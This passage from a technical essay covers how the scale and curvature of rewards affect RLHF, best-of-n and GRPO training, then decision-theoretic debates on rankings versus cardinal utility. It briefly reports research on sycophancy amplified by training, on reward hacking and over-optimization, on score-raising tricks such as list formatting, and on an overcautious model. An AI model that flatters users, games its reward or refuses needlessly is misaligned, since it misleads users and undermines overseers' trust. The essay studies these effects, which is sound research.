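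Curvature can also determine whether training makes a model flatter its users more or less often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when the penalty is strong, the change in how often a model flatters is roughly proportional to the covariance between flattery and reward. Suppose that half the model's answers are flattering, that these are equally often A or C, and that frank answers are always B. Flattering answers have the higher average reward under g (5 against 4) and the lower one under ln g (1.10 against 1.39), so training with a strong penalty makes flattery more common under g and less common under ln g. Once β falls below 2, however, flattery increases under ln g too, because training then raises the frequency of C by more than it lowers that of A.

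### Taking the scale from the reference model

Best-of-n uses the reward model only to rank responses, and the spacing between them comes from how often the reference model produces each one. Let u be a response's quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each response by n·u^(n−1), a formula that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses. Since u^(n−1) = exp((n−1)·ln u), this is exactly the policy that KL-penalized training would reach with ln u as the reward and β = 1/(n−1).

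Developers can do the same in training. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its quantile u under the reference model and proves that the result is identical for every strictly increasing change of scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also trains on quantiles, which makes Z easy to calculate. For ordinary rewards Z is a sum over every possible response, but quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z = β·(e^(1/β) − 1). The developer still has to choose whether to train on u, ln u or another function of u, because the ranking doesn't determine which one to use.

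### Standardizing within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, compares several responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which raises its probability if positive and lowers it if negative:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This removes the zero and the unit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives a short proof that two rewards become identical after standardizing if they differ by a positive affine transformation. A curved difference remains, as a group containing one each of A, B and C shows:

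| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | −1.11 | −0.20 | 1.31 |
| √g | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| ln g | −1.32 | 0.21 | 1.11 |

Training discourages B under g and encourages it under ln g. In this group, B has a positive advantage exactly when an expected-utility maximizer would prefer B to an even chance of A or C. *GRRM* (2026), a machine translation paper, concludes from the GRPO formula that GRPO relies on the reward model to rank each group accurately. That is correct, but an accurate ranking doesn't determine which middle responses training encourages.

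Curvature makes no difference in two common cases. The first is a group of two responses with different rewards, where the advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the order counts, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out. The second is a reward that takes only two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because any increasing change of scale is affine on two values.

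Standardizing also discards the common unit across prompts. If the best response is worth 100 more than the worst on one prompt and 0.2 more on another, both prompts get advantages of the same size. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem allows rescaling only by the same factor for all prompts, so GRPO can resolve conflicts between prompts differently from training on the original rewards.

*GOPO* (2026) drops the remaining spacing as well. It ranks the G responses in a group and gives the one in position ρ an advantage of

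2 − 4·(ρ − 1)/(G − 1),

so the best gets 2, the worst gets −2 and the rest are equally spaced. The paper claims that this improves on GRPO for tasks without checkable answers. Training is then the same under every increasing φ, but equal spacing is itself a choice of scale. It also gives the full range of advantages to a group of nearly identical responses, where the ranking may be mostly noise.

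Suppose a rank-based reward gives each response the share of the others in its group that it beats. Without ties, these rewards always average one half, so no policy can raise the expected reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still pushes the model towards responses that beat the others in their group. The model can improve this way while its average reward stays at one half.

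### How fast training moves

Scale also affects how long training takes. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, raise the probability of responses that score above average. If the model's likely responses all have almost the same score, each update changes the model very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken over the initial model's own responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises this lower bound tenfold, however accurate the ranking is.

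In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by altering the true reward to give it a low variance without changing any ranking. Four of the six appear below with the true reward.

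| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

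Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the data, one inaccurate model worked better than the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was constructed to illustrate the effect. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because longer training on an inaccurate reward can make the true reward level off or fall.

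Razin and colleagues built the low-variance model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which limits what the experiment shows about curvature. Within each prompt this changes only the unit, so the experiment shows the effect of losing a common unit across prompts. The factor also changes where training would eventually end up, because it is equivalent to making β a thousand times larger on those prompts. GRPO would largely cancel the factor by dividing by each group's standard deviation, but the method used here only subtracts an average.

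The theorem also covers curved changes of scale. Suppose g and ln g are each rescaled so that A is at 0 and C is at 1, and the model at first produces only A and B, equally often. The reward variance is then 0.035 under g and 0.100 under ln g. When the model later produces only B and C, equally often, the variances are 0.098 and 0.034. We should therefore expect ln g to speed up the move away from A, and g to speed up the later move from B to C.

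### Choosing a curve on purpose

If every increasing transformation preserves the ranking, a developer can look for the one that trains best. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and want the trained model to produce responses in proportion to π_ref·P(good)^(1/β). Comparing this with π_ref·exp(r/β) shows that the reward should be ln P(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is

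ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and r_ref is the score of the reference response.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes using σ itself, averaged over several reference responses. With one reference response and β = 1, a response with the higher chance of beating the reference gains on the other by the following factor:

| Chances of beating the reference | Raw reward | ln σ | σ |
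|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 50% | 99 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 50% and 99% | 99 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Both σ and ln σ flatten the top of the scale, where a reward model is unlikely to tell excellent responses apart reliably. At the bottom, only ln σ still penalizes very bad responses heavily.

Wang and colleagues tested ln σ on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. To detect over-optimization, they judged the results with a larger reward model and a prompted language model, neither of which the policy had trained on. For helpfulness and harmlessness separately, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw one at every distance from the reference model. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two tricks that raise scores.

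Centring the scores alone made no difference, as the formula for π* predicts. Applying the curve to uncentred scores gave worse results than the raw reward. Bradley–Terry data don't determine where zero lies on each prompt's reward scale, so without a reference response the curve flattens at an arbitrary point.

With two rewards, the transformation changes the trade-off between aims. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but adding the transformed rewards, ln σ, is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second. This can affect even best-of-n, because each reward is transformed before the two are added. Wang and colleagues found gains in both best-of-n and reinforcement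 learning. However, they counted a response as a win only if it beat the original model's median on both aims, which is close to what the transformation is designed to achieve. A developer who would accept less harmlessness for more helpfulness might prefer the raw sum.

Later papers differ on how much spacing to keep. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* keeps it where responses are close to the reference in quality, while *GOPO* keeps none. Whitfill and Slocum recorded preferences as amounts of money because the order of responses doesn't show how much is at stake.

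### The upper tail and imperfect rewards

A reward model's score U is the sum of a response's true value V and an error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well a KL penalty protects depends on how often X is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential as x grows.

Suppose one in every 100,000 of a policy's responses scores a million, which adds about 10 to its average score. If α is the new frequency of such scores and q the old one, the KL divergence is about α·ln(α/q). This is about 0.00016 with a heavy tail where q = 1/x², and about 10 with q = e^(−x). In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence while nearly all its responses stay the same. If the very high scores come from errors, the average true value hardly changes.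 If the error X and the true value V are instead independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the expected true value without bound. Kwa and colleagues note that the bad policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not produce them.

A ranking doesn't determine whether the scores have a heavy tail. If the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x², the chance that its logarithm exceeds x is e^(−2x), so the logarithm has a light tail. Exponentiating a normally distributed score makes its tail heavy. A developer can therefore remove a heavy tail with a suitable φ, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe. The bound has to apply to each score before averaging, because a few enormous scores can still produce a high average if only a function of the average is bounded.

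Bounding the reward doesn't correct its ranking, though, so if the highest scores come mostly from errors, the same responses remain at the top under every φ. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only the responses that score above a threshold. When the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected responses back to the average for all responses. Keeping the top 1 or 0.01 per cent uses only the ranking, so no change of scale can improve the result.

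φ can change how strongly training favours the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the reference model produces a high-scoring but worthless response once in a million samples. Best-of-100 makes it at most 100 times as likely, or once in 10,000. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it becomes as common as all the other responses together if its score is about 14 higher than theirs.

Best-of-n can still perform worse if n is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that the expected true reward can rise with n, peak and then fall, and gives conditions under which it changes direction at most once. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal for win rate, but finds that it is prone to the same kind of over-optimization. Its remedy is to approximate sampling from the reference model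 restricted to responses above a threshold, which keeps performance from declining as n grows.

Much of this theory assumes that errors are independent of true value, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the danger to the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and they distinguish merely useless over-optimization from harmful over-optimization. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and describes a milder case with light tails, in which the measure stops correlating with the goal but the goal keeps improving.

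Current reward models seem to be light-tailed, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts by a Llama model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but producing the best of these 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the paper tests its alternative to the KL penalty on rewards constructed to be heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed rewards could still arise on unfamiliar prompts, or if a developer stretched the top of the scale.

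### The scale of a reward and the scale of a goal

A reward's scale can affect what a model does without becoming the scale of a goal that the model holds. In best-of-n sampling the model never changes, so any scale belongs to the selection procedure. After KL-penalized training, anyone who knows π_ref and β can calculate β·ln(π/π_ref), which equals the reward up to a constant if training has reached its optimum. But the same calculation gives a "reward" for any model, including one that has only learned how often to write each response. Developers also tend to stop training after a few epochs, and the result then partly reflects how far training got.

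Suppose training with √g leaves a model producing A, B and C in shares of 9.0, 24.5 and 66.5 per cent. These shares don't determine what it would do if offered a choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If it has a goal, it might value the outcomes by √g and be indifferent, or value them by g and gamble. To find out, an observer would have to offer it such choices. Even when a model is explicitly taught a scale, the scale may not carry over exactly, as with the overcautious Gemma model of Dhoot and colleagues.

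## Is a ranking without a scale a determinate goal?

Suppose an observer knows that an agent ranks C above B and B above A, and the agent has never faced a gamble among them. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether such a ranking leaves anything out. Their arguments suggest four answers to the question of whether the observer knows the agent's goal.

| Answer | Is the ranking a determinate goal? | B or an even chance of A or C? |
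|---|---|---|
| Ordinalist | yes, it is the agent's whole preference among outcomes | depends on the agent's attitude to risk, a separate matter |
| Realist | no, it omits how much better one outcome is than another | depends partly on facts missing from the ranking |
| Relative | for some questions but not others | no determinate answer |
| Incompleteness | yes, but the goal is the whole class of readings | the agent prefers neither |

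### The ranking as the whole preference

In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that economics needs only the order in which a person ranks the options. Hicks and Allen's theory of demand supports this view, known as ordinalism, since it explains purchases without a scale. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide ordinalism into three tenets: utility functions merely represent preferences, preferences merely order the options, and choices merely reveal that order. The second tenet excludes claims such as "she prefers hot chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea". Allen gave the usual reason in 1935, when he wrote that choices can't express how strong a preference is, so the only evidence of its strength is introspection or asking other people about their experiences.

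To an ordinalist, an agent's choices between gambles are just another ranking, this time of lotteries. An agent that maximizes the expected value of ln g makes the same choices as one that values outcomes by g and picks the lottery with the highest geometric mean, because the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. An even chance of A or C has a geometric mean of √(1 × 9) = 3, so both agents prefer B, which is worth 4. An ordinalist sees no further fact about which description is correct. Baccelli and Mongin make a similar point by calling von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility only *relatively* cardinal. It is unique up to a positive affine change only if we insist on ranking lotteries by expected value.

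Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two meanings of "utility" in his 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*. In the classic sense, utility is an amount of satisfaction, while in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense it is a number used to predict choices among gambles.

It is easy to confuse the two. If an agent prefers B to an even chance of A or C, then u(B) > ½·u(A) + ½·u(C), which rearranges to

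u(B) − u(A) > u(C) − u(B).

This looks like evidence that the agent considers the first step the bigger improvement. Baccelli and Mongin side with Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who replied in 1957 that without further assumptions the differences describe attitudes to risk rather than strengths of preference. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, show exactly when the two scales coincide. For example, they coincide if the agent judges an outcome to be midway between two others whenever it finds that outcome as good as an even chance of the two.

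The ordinalist answer is convincing for choices among sure outcomes. For other choices, it makes the goal determinate by treating whatever the ranking omits as separate from the goal. An observer who wants to predict the agent, or act for it, still needs to know the omitted part. Two agents that both want more resources can choose differently between a safe share and a gamble for everything, whether we call this a difference in goals or in attitudes to risk.

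### Strength of preference as a fact

Realists reject the second tenet, that preferences only order the options. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange thought people can also compare the move from A to B with the move from B to C, but his followers relied on introspection as evidence. The philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected the third tenet as well, because he thought choices could reveal such comparisons.

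In an example that Suppes published with Muriel Winet, a housewife owns a toaster and a floor waxer. She can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, this suggests that the waffle iron improves on the toaster by more than the blender improves on the waxer. Baccelli and Mongin examine three ways of getting strengths of preference from choices and accept only the one that uses such trades. They reject gambles for Luce and Raiffa's reason, and choice frequencies partly because theories of random choice are meant for people who have no stable ranking or make mistakes in following one.

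An experimenter who offered the housewife only exchanges that left her worse off would have to force her to pick one. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments on gambles are artificial too. The experimenter can also avoid forcing her by asking about the reverse exchanges, since the exchange she would gain more from is also the one she would lose more by reversing.

They don't discuss a problem with this test. The housewife is choosing between two pairs of appliances, a waffle iron with a waxer or a toaster with a blender. Her choice shows which improvement is larger only if the value of each appliance doesn't depend on what she owns with it. If she uses the toaster and the blender together for breakfast, her choice partly reflects the value of having both. The test therefore measures value on a scale where the values of separate appliances add up, as other trade-offs do. In a later article,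 Baccelli describes a common view that theorists must assume utility differences unless they can derive them from choices under risk, choices over time or another additive structure. The appliance test doesn't seem to be an exception, since it also relies on an additive structure.

Even reliable comparisons of improvements give only a relatively cardinal scale. Comparisons that fit differences in u also fit ratios of e^u, because e^(u(B))/e^(u(A)) = e^(u(B) − u(A)), which increases with the difference. The comparisons therefore can't show whether differences or ratios are the true measure of strength. Baccelli and Mongin accept this limit and still regard the scale as a representation of strengths of preference.

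### Do gambles measure welfare?

Welfare economists have long disputed whether there is a fact about scale beyond what rankings of lotteries show. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proved from three assumptions that overall good is a sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He assumed that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the conditions of expected utility, that the ranking by overall goodness does too, and that a lottery is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Harsanyi took this as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of people's well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure well-being.

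Suppose two people both have ln g as their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, with equal weight on each person's utility. We can put one person in A and the other in C, or both in B. Putting both in B gives a higher total of ln g but a lower total of g, as when an agent adds two aims. It is therefore better by Harsanyi's theorem. If well-being is ln g, this choice maximizes total well-being, as utilitarianism recommends. If well-being is g, it lowers the total from 10 to 8, and the theorem instead supports prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

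Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarizes Sen's objection that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, but Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility. Weymark had formalized this objection, but he concedes that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's objection without examining it further.

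In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is only about the meaning of "well-being". In an imaginary dialogue, Sen has one speaker say that his welfare numbers "reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps" and come from introspection. Greaves replies that introspection can't show that a term has a definite meaning. If someone asked whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, claiming an inner sense of blorgness would not show that the word has a meaning. She also rejects the opposite demand that every term have its own measuring procedure. Physicists can't measure mass without using other theoretical notions, such as force, yet "mass" has a meaning.

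Greaves's closest parallel to a ranking without a scale is the size of cubic packages. People agree about which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. Greaves suggests that before the 1940s "well-being" was similarly indeterminate between several scales. If so, Harsanyi was free to specify one, as a physicist may specify that "mass" means rest mass.

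Greaves considers rival scales that don't depend on gambles. If well-being is happiness, one could count the distinguishable states of happiness between two levels, or find a physical quantity, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, that determines how happy someone is. She objects that a physical scale need not match how much a change matters. There might be many more distinguishable states between two high levels of happiness than between two low levels, even if people would judge the two differences equal. A scale based on how good gambles are for a person at least reflects how much changes matter. Her conclusion is tentative because it depends on an unfinished theory of how words get their meanings.

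To repair the theory, Fleurbaey and Mongin add a separate quantity for true well-being, with axioms that make it agree with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves thinks the symbol for this quantity has no meaning until someone specifies a scale. Greaves also thinks "well-being" can't refer to a mere ranking, since everyone accepts that $100 helps a person more when they are very poor than when they are comfortable.

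I think Greaves is right about Harsanyi's theorem, but her argument doesn't solve the problem of an unknown scale for a recovered goal variable. Harsanyi starts with each person's ranking of lotteries, so calling welfare g or ln g doesn't change any choice in the example. An observer who has only a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't know how the agent ranks lotteries. An agent that maximizes the expected value of g behaves differently from one that maximizes the expected value of ln g, and the observer can't find out which it is by choosing a definition of "goal".

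### What every reading agrees on

Greaves uses a standard philosophical account of vagueness, on which a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Applied to a recovered variable, this account gives the relative answer that a goal is determinate for a question exactly when the question has the same answer on every admissible interpretation. "C is better than B" is then true, and "B is better than an even chance of A or C" is neither true nor false. The same idea underlies the meaningfulness test for scales and the tolerance condition of Skalse and colleagues.

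This answer explains why a ranking can be enough for one user and useless for another. But it gives no rule for choosing when the readings disagree, and an agent offered B or the gamble still has to choose. A defender can reply that such a rule is a further assumption about the agent, which the ranking doesn't include.

The verdicts also depend on which readings are admissible. If the sign is unknown, "C is better than B" is no longer determinate, but "B is not the best of the three" is still true on every reading. On every reading, either B is at least as good as the gamble or the gamble is at least as good as B, so this "either–or" sentence is true even though neither half is true on every reading. The same oddity is familiar from discussions of vagueness.

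### The whole class as the goal

The fourth answer treats this disagreement as part of the agent's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that early scholars already doubted whether this holds in practice. Without completeness, a set 𝒰 of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) calls such a set a multi-representation. For lotteries, it means that

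L is at least as good as M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in 𝒰.

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that an agent has preferences of this form if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, including a suitable version of continuity.

If 𝒰 contains every strictly increasing reading, the only strict preferences left are those given by first-order stochastic dominance. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* gives three lotteries that show how little this settles. With C as the best outcome, they have the following expected utilities:

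| Reading | P: 20% A, 30% B, 50% C | Q: 10% A, 30% B, 60% C | R: 30% A, 70% C |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| √g | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| ln g | 1.51 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| g² | 45.5 | 53.5 | 57.0 |
| −1/g | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.38 |

Every reading ranks Q above P, because Q dominates P. The reading g² ranks R above Q, while the others rank it below. The first four readings rank R above P, but −1/g, which is also strictly increasing, ranks R below P. An observer who checked only the first four might therefore conclude that the agent prefers R to P.

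The resulting agent has very few preferences about risk. If a gamble gives C with probability p and A otherwise, the agent has no preference between it and B for any p strictly between 0 and 1, even if the chance of A is one in a billion. This is not indifference, because raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the gamble strictly better, yet the agent still has no preference between it and B.

Restricting 𝒰 gives the agent more preferences. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) notes that allowing only increasing, concave utility functions gives second-order stochastic dominance. If every reading is concave in g, B sits at 0.375 or higher on a scale from A to C, so the agent prefers B whenever p is below 0.375. But this restriction depends on the spacing between values of g, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

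If 𝒰 contains −u for every reading u, no lottery is strictly better than another under every reading, because whichever lottery is better under u is worse under −u. If 𝒰 contains every increasing and every decreasing reading, L and M are equally good under every reading only if they give each outcome the same probability.

An agent with incomplete preferences may choose any option to which it prefers no other. If 𝒰 contains g and −g, the agent may therefore choose B from A, B and C. On the relative answer, however, B is determinately not the best option. The two answers use the same class of readings but differ on whether B is a reasonable choice.

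A well-known objection is that such an agent can trade itself into a worse position. It might swap a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of C for B, and then swap B for a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of C. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends with a gamble dominated by the one it started with. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

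*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises a less familiar problem, which is that an agent that follows a set of utilities must sometimes violate Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Suppose an agent has two aims with known scales but doesn't know how much weight to give each. It can have the values (4, 4) for certain or an even chance of (1, 9) or (9, 1). With any weights that add up to one, the gamble is worth 5 and the sure option 4, so the agent prefers the gamble. But it prefers neither (1, 9) nor (9, 1) to (4, 4), because each is better than (4, 4) under some weights and worse under others.

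The problem doesn't arise for a single ranking with a known direction, because if one lottery dominates another, its best outcome is better than the other's worst. The incompleteness answer is therefore consistent for a bare ranking, but it still needs evidence that the agent's preferences have these gaps.

### An unknown scale or no scale

*Revealed Convex Preference* describes the functions in 𝒰 as plausible candidates for the agent's own preferences, which suggests that one may be right and the agent is unsure which. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions a decision maker composed of several agents, each with its own utility function, so no single function has to be the right one. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but more evidence could reveal the scale in the first case, while the second may have no single correct scale.

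Suppose two chess programs both calculate to the end of the game, compare the possible results and play identical moves. The first contains only instructions for comparing results. The second also has an unused routine for games with dice, which counts a draw as half a win and averages over the rolls. This routine gives the second program a scale, even though nobody could discover it by watching the program play ordinary chess. The first program would stop with an error if someone added dice, so it has no scale for gambles. It might store loss, draw and win as 0, 1 and 2, but these numbers would only label the order.

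An agent's dispositions can settle its attitude to gambles even if it has never faced one, because what it would do if offered B or a gamble may already be a fact about it. This is true of the second program but not of the first. Programmers could add dice to the first program and count a draw as either a tenth of a win or nine tenths, and both versions would play ordinary chess exactly as before.

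The reply is stronger for language models, which can answer almost any question about a gamble. But those answers don't necessarily define a scale. A model might switch from B to the gamble at p = 0.3 with one wording and at p = 0.5 with another, and although each answer is determinate, no single utility function fits both.

An observer can test for a settled attitude by offering the gamble, in different wordings and orders, to fresh copies of the agent, whose answers can't be influenced by earlier questions. If the break-even probability is always close to 0.375 and is consistent with the probabilities for other outcomes, the agent very probably had a scale before anyone asked. If the answers range from 0.3 to 0.5 with no sign of a true value, the class of possible readings is smaller but still contains many, all of which agree that B is better when p is below 0.3 and that the gamble is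 better when p is above 0.5. If the answers cover the whole range from 0 to 1, the agent may have only a ranking and no scale.

An agent that wasn't trained on gambles may therefore still have a scale, since it may have acquired a stable attitude toward gambles from something else. Training on gambles doesn't guarantee a scale either. Whether the scale is unknown or doesn't exist also affects how an assistant should act. If it exists but is unknown, the assistant can make a mistake by choosing B for an agent that would gamble, and it may be worth asking more questions. If there is no scale, neither choice goes against the agent's goal, and more questions may create a preference instead of discovering one.

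### Why averaging the readings doesn't help

An observer who tries to avoid the problem by giving each reading a probability and maximizing the average utility must first normalize the readings, which means choosing a common unit for them. Suppose g and ln g are equally likely. Multiplying either one by 100 would not change what it implies about lotteries, but it would change the average.

One common method gives every reading the same range, and another gives every reading the same variance. The range depends only on the best and worst outcomes, while the variance also depends on the outcomes in between and on how common each outcome is. The table below shows B's position on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1, so an even chance of A or C beats B if B's position is below 0.5.

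| Normalization | Weight on ln g relative to g | B's position in the average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.430 | gamble |
| Equal range | 3.641 | 0.503 | B |
| Equal variance, all outcomes equally common | 3.637 | 0.503 | B |
| Equal variance, 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 3.027 | 0.491 | gamble |

The range is 8 for g and 2.197 for ln g, so equalizing the ranges gives ln g a weight of 3.641. Equalizing the standard deviations instead gives a weight that depends on how common each outcome is. When the three outcomes are equally common, the standard deviations are 3.300 and 0.907, and the weight is almost the same. When C is rare, they are 2.414 and 0.798, and the lower weight on ln g reverses the choice. The ranking doesn't determine which frequencies to use, or whether to equalize ranges or standard deviations.

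Equalizing the ranges also makes the choice depend on outcomes that neither option can produce. Suppose we add an outcome D with g = 100. The ranges of g and ln g become 99 and 4.605, the weight on ln g rises to 21.5, and B moves to 0.594 of the way from A to C. An observer choosing between B and a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of C and a 45 per cent chance of A would choose the gamble before we add D and B afterwards, although neither option can lead to D.

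Any positively weighted average of increasing readings is itself an increasing reading, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing one scale from the class.
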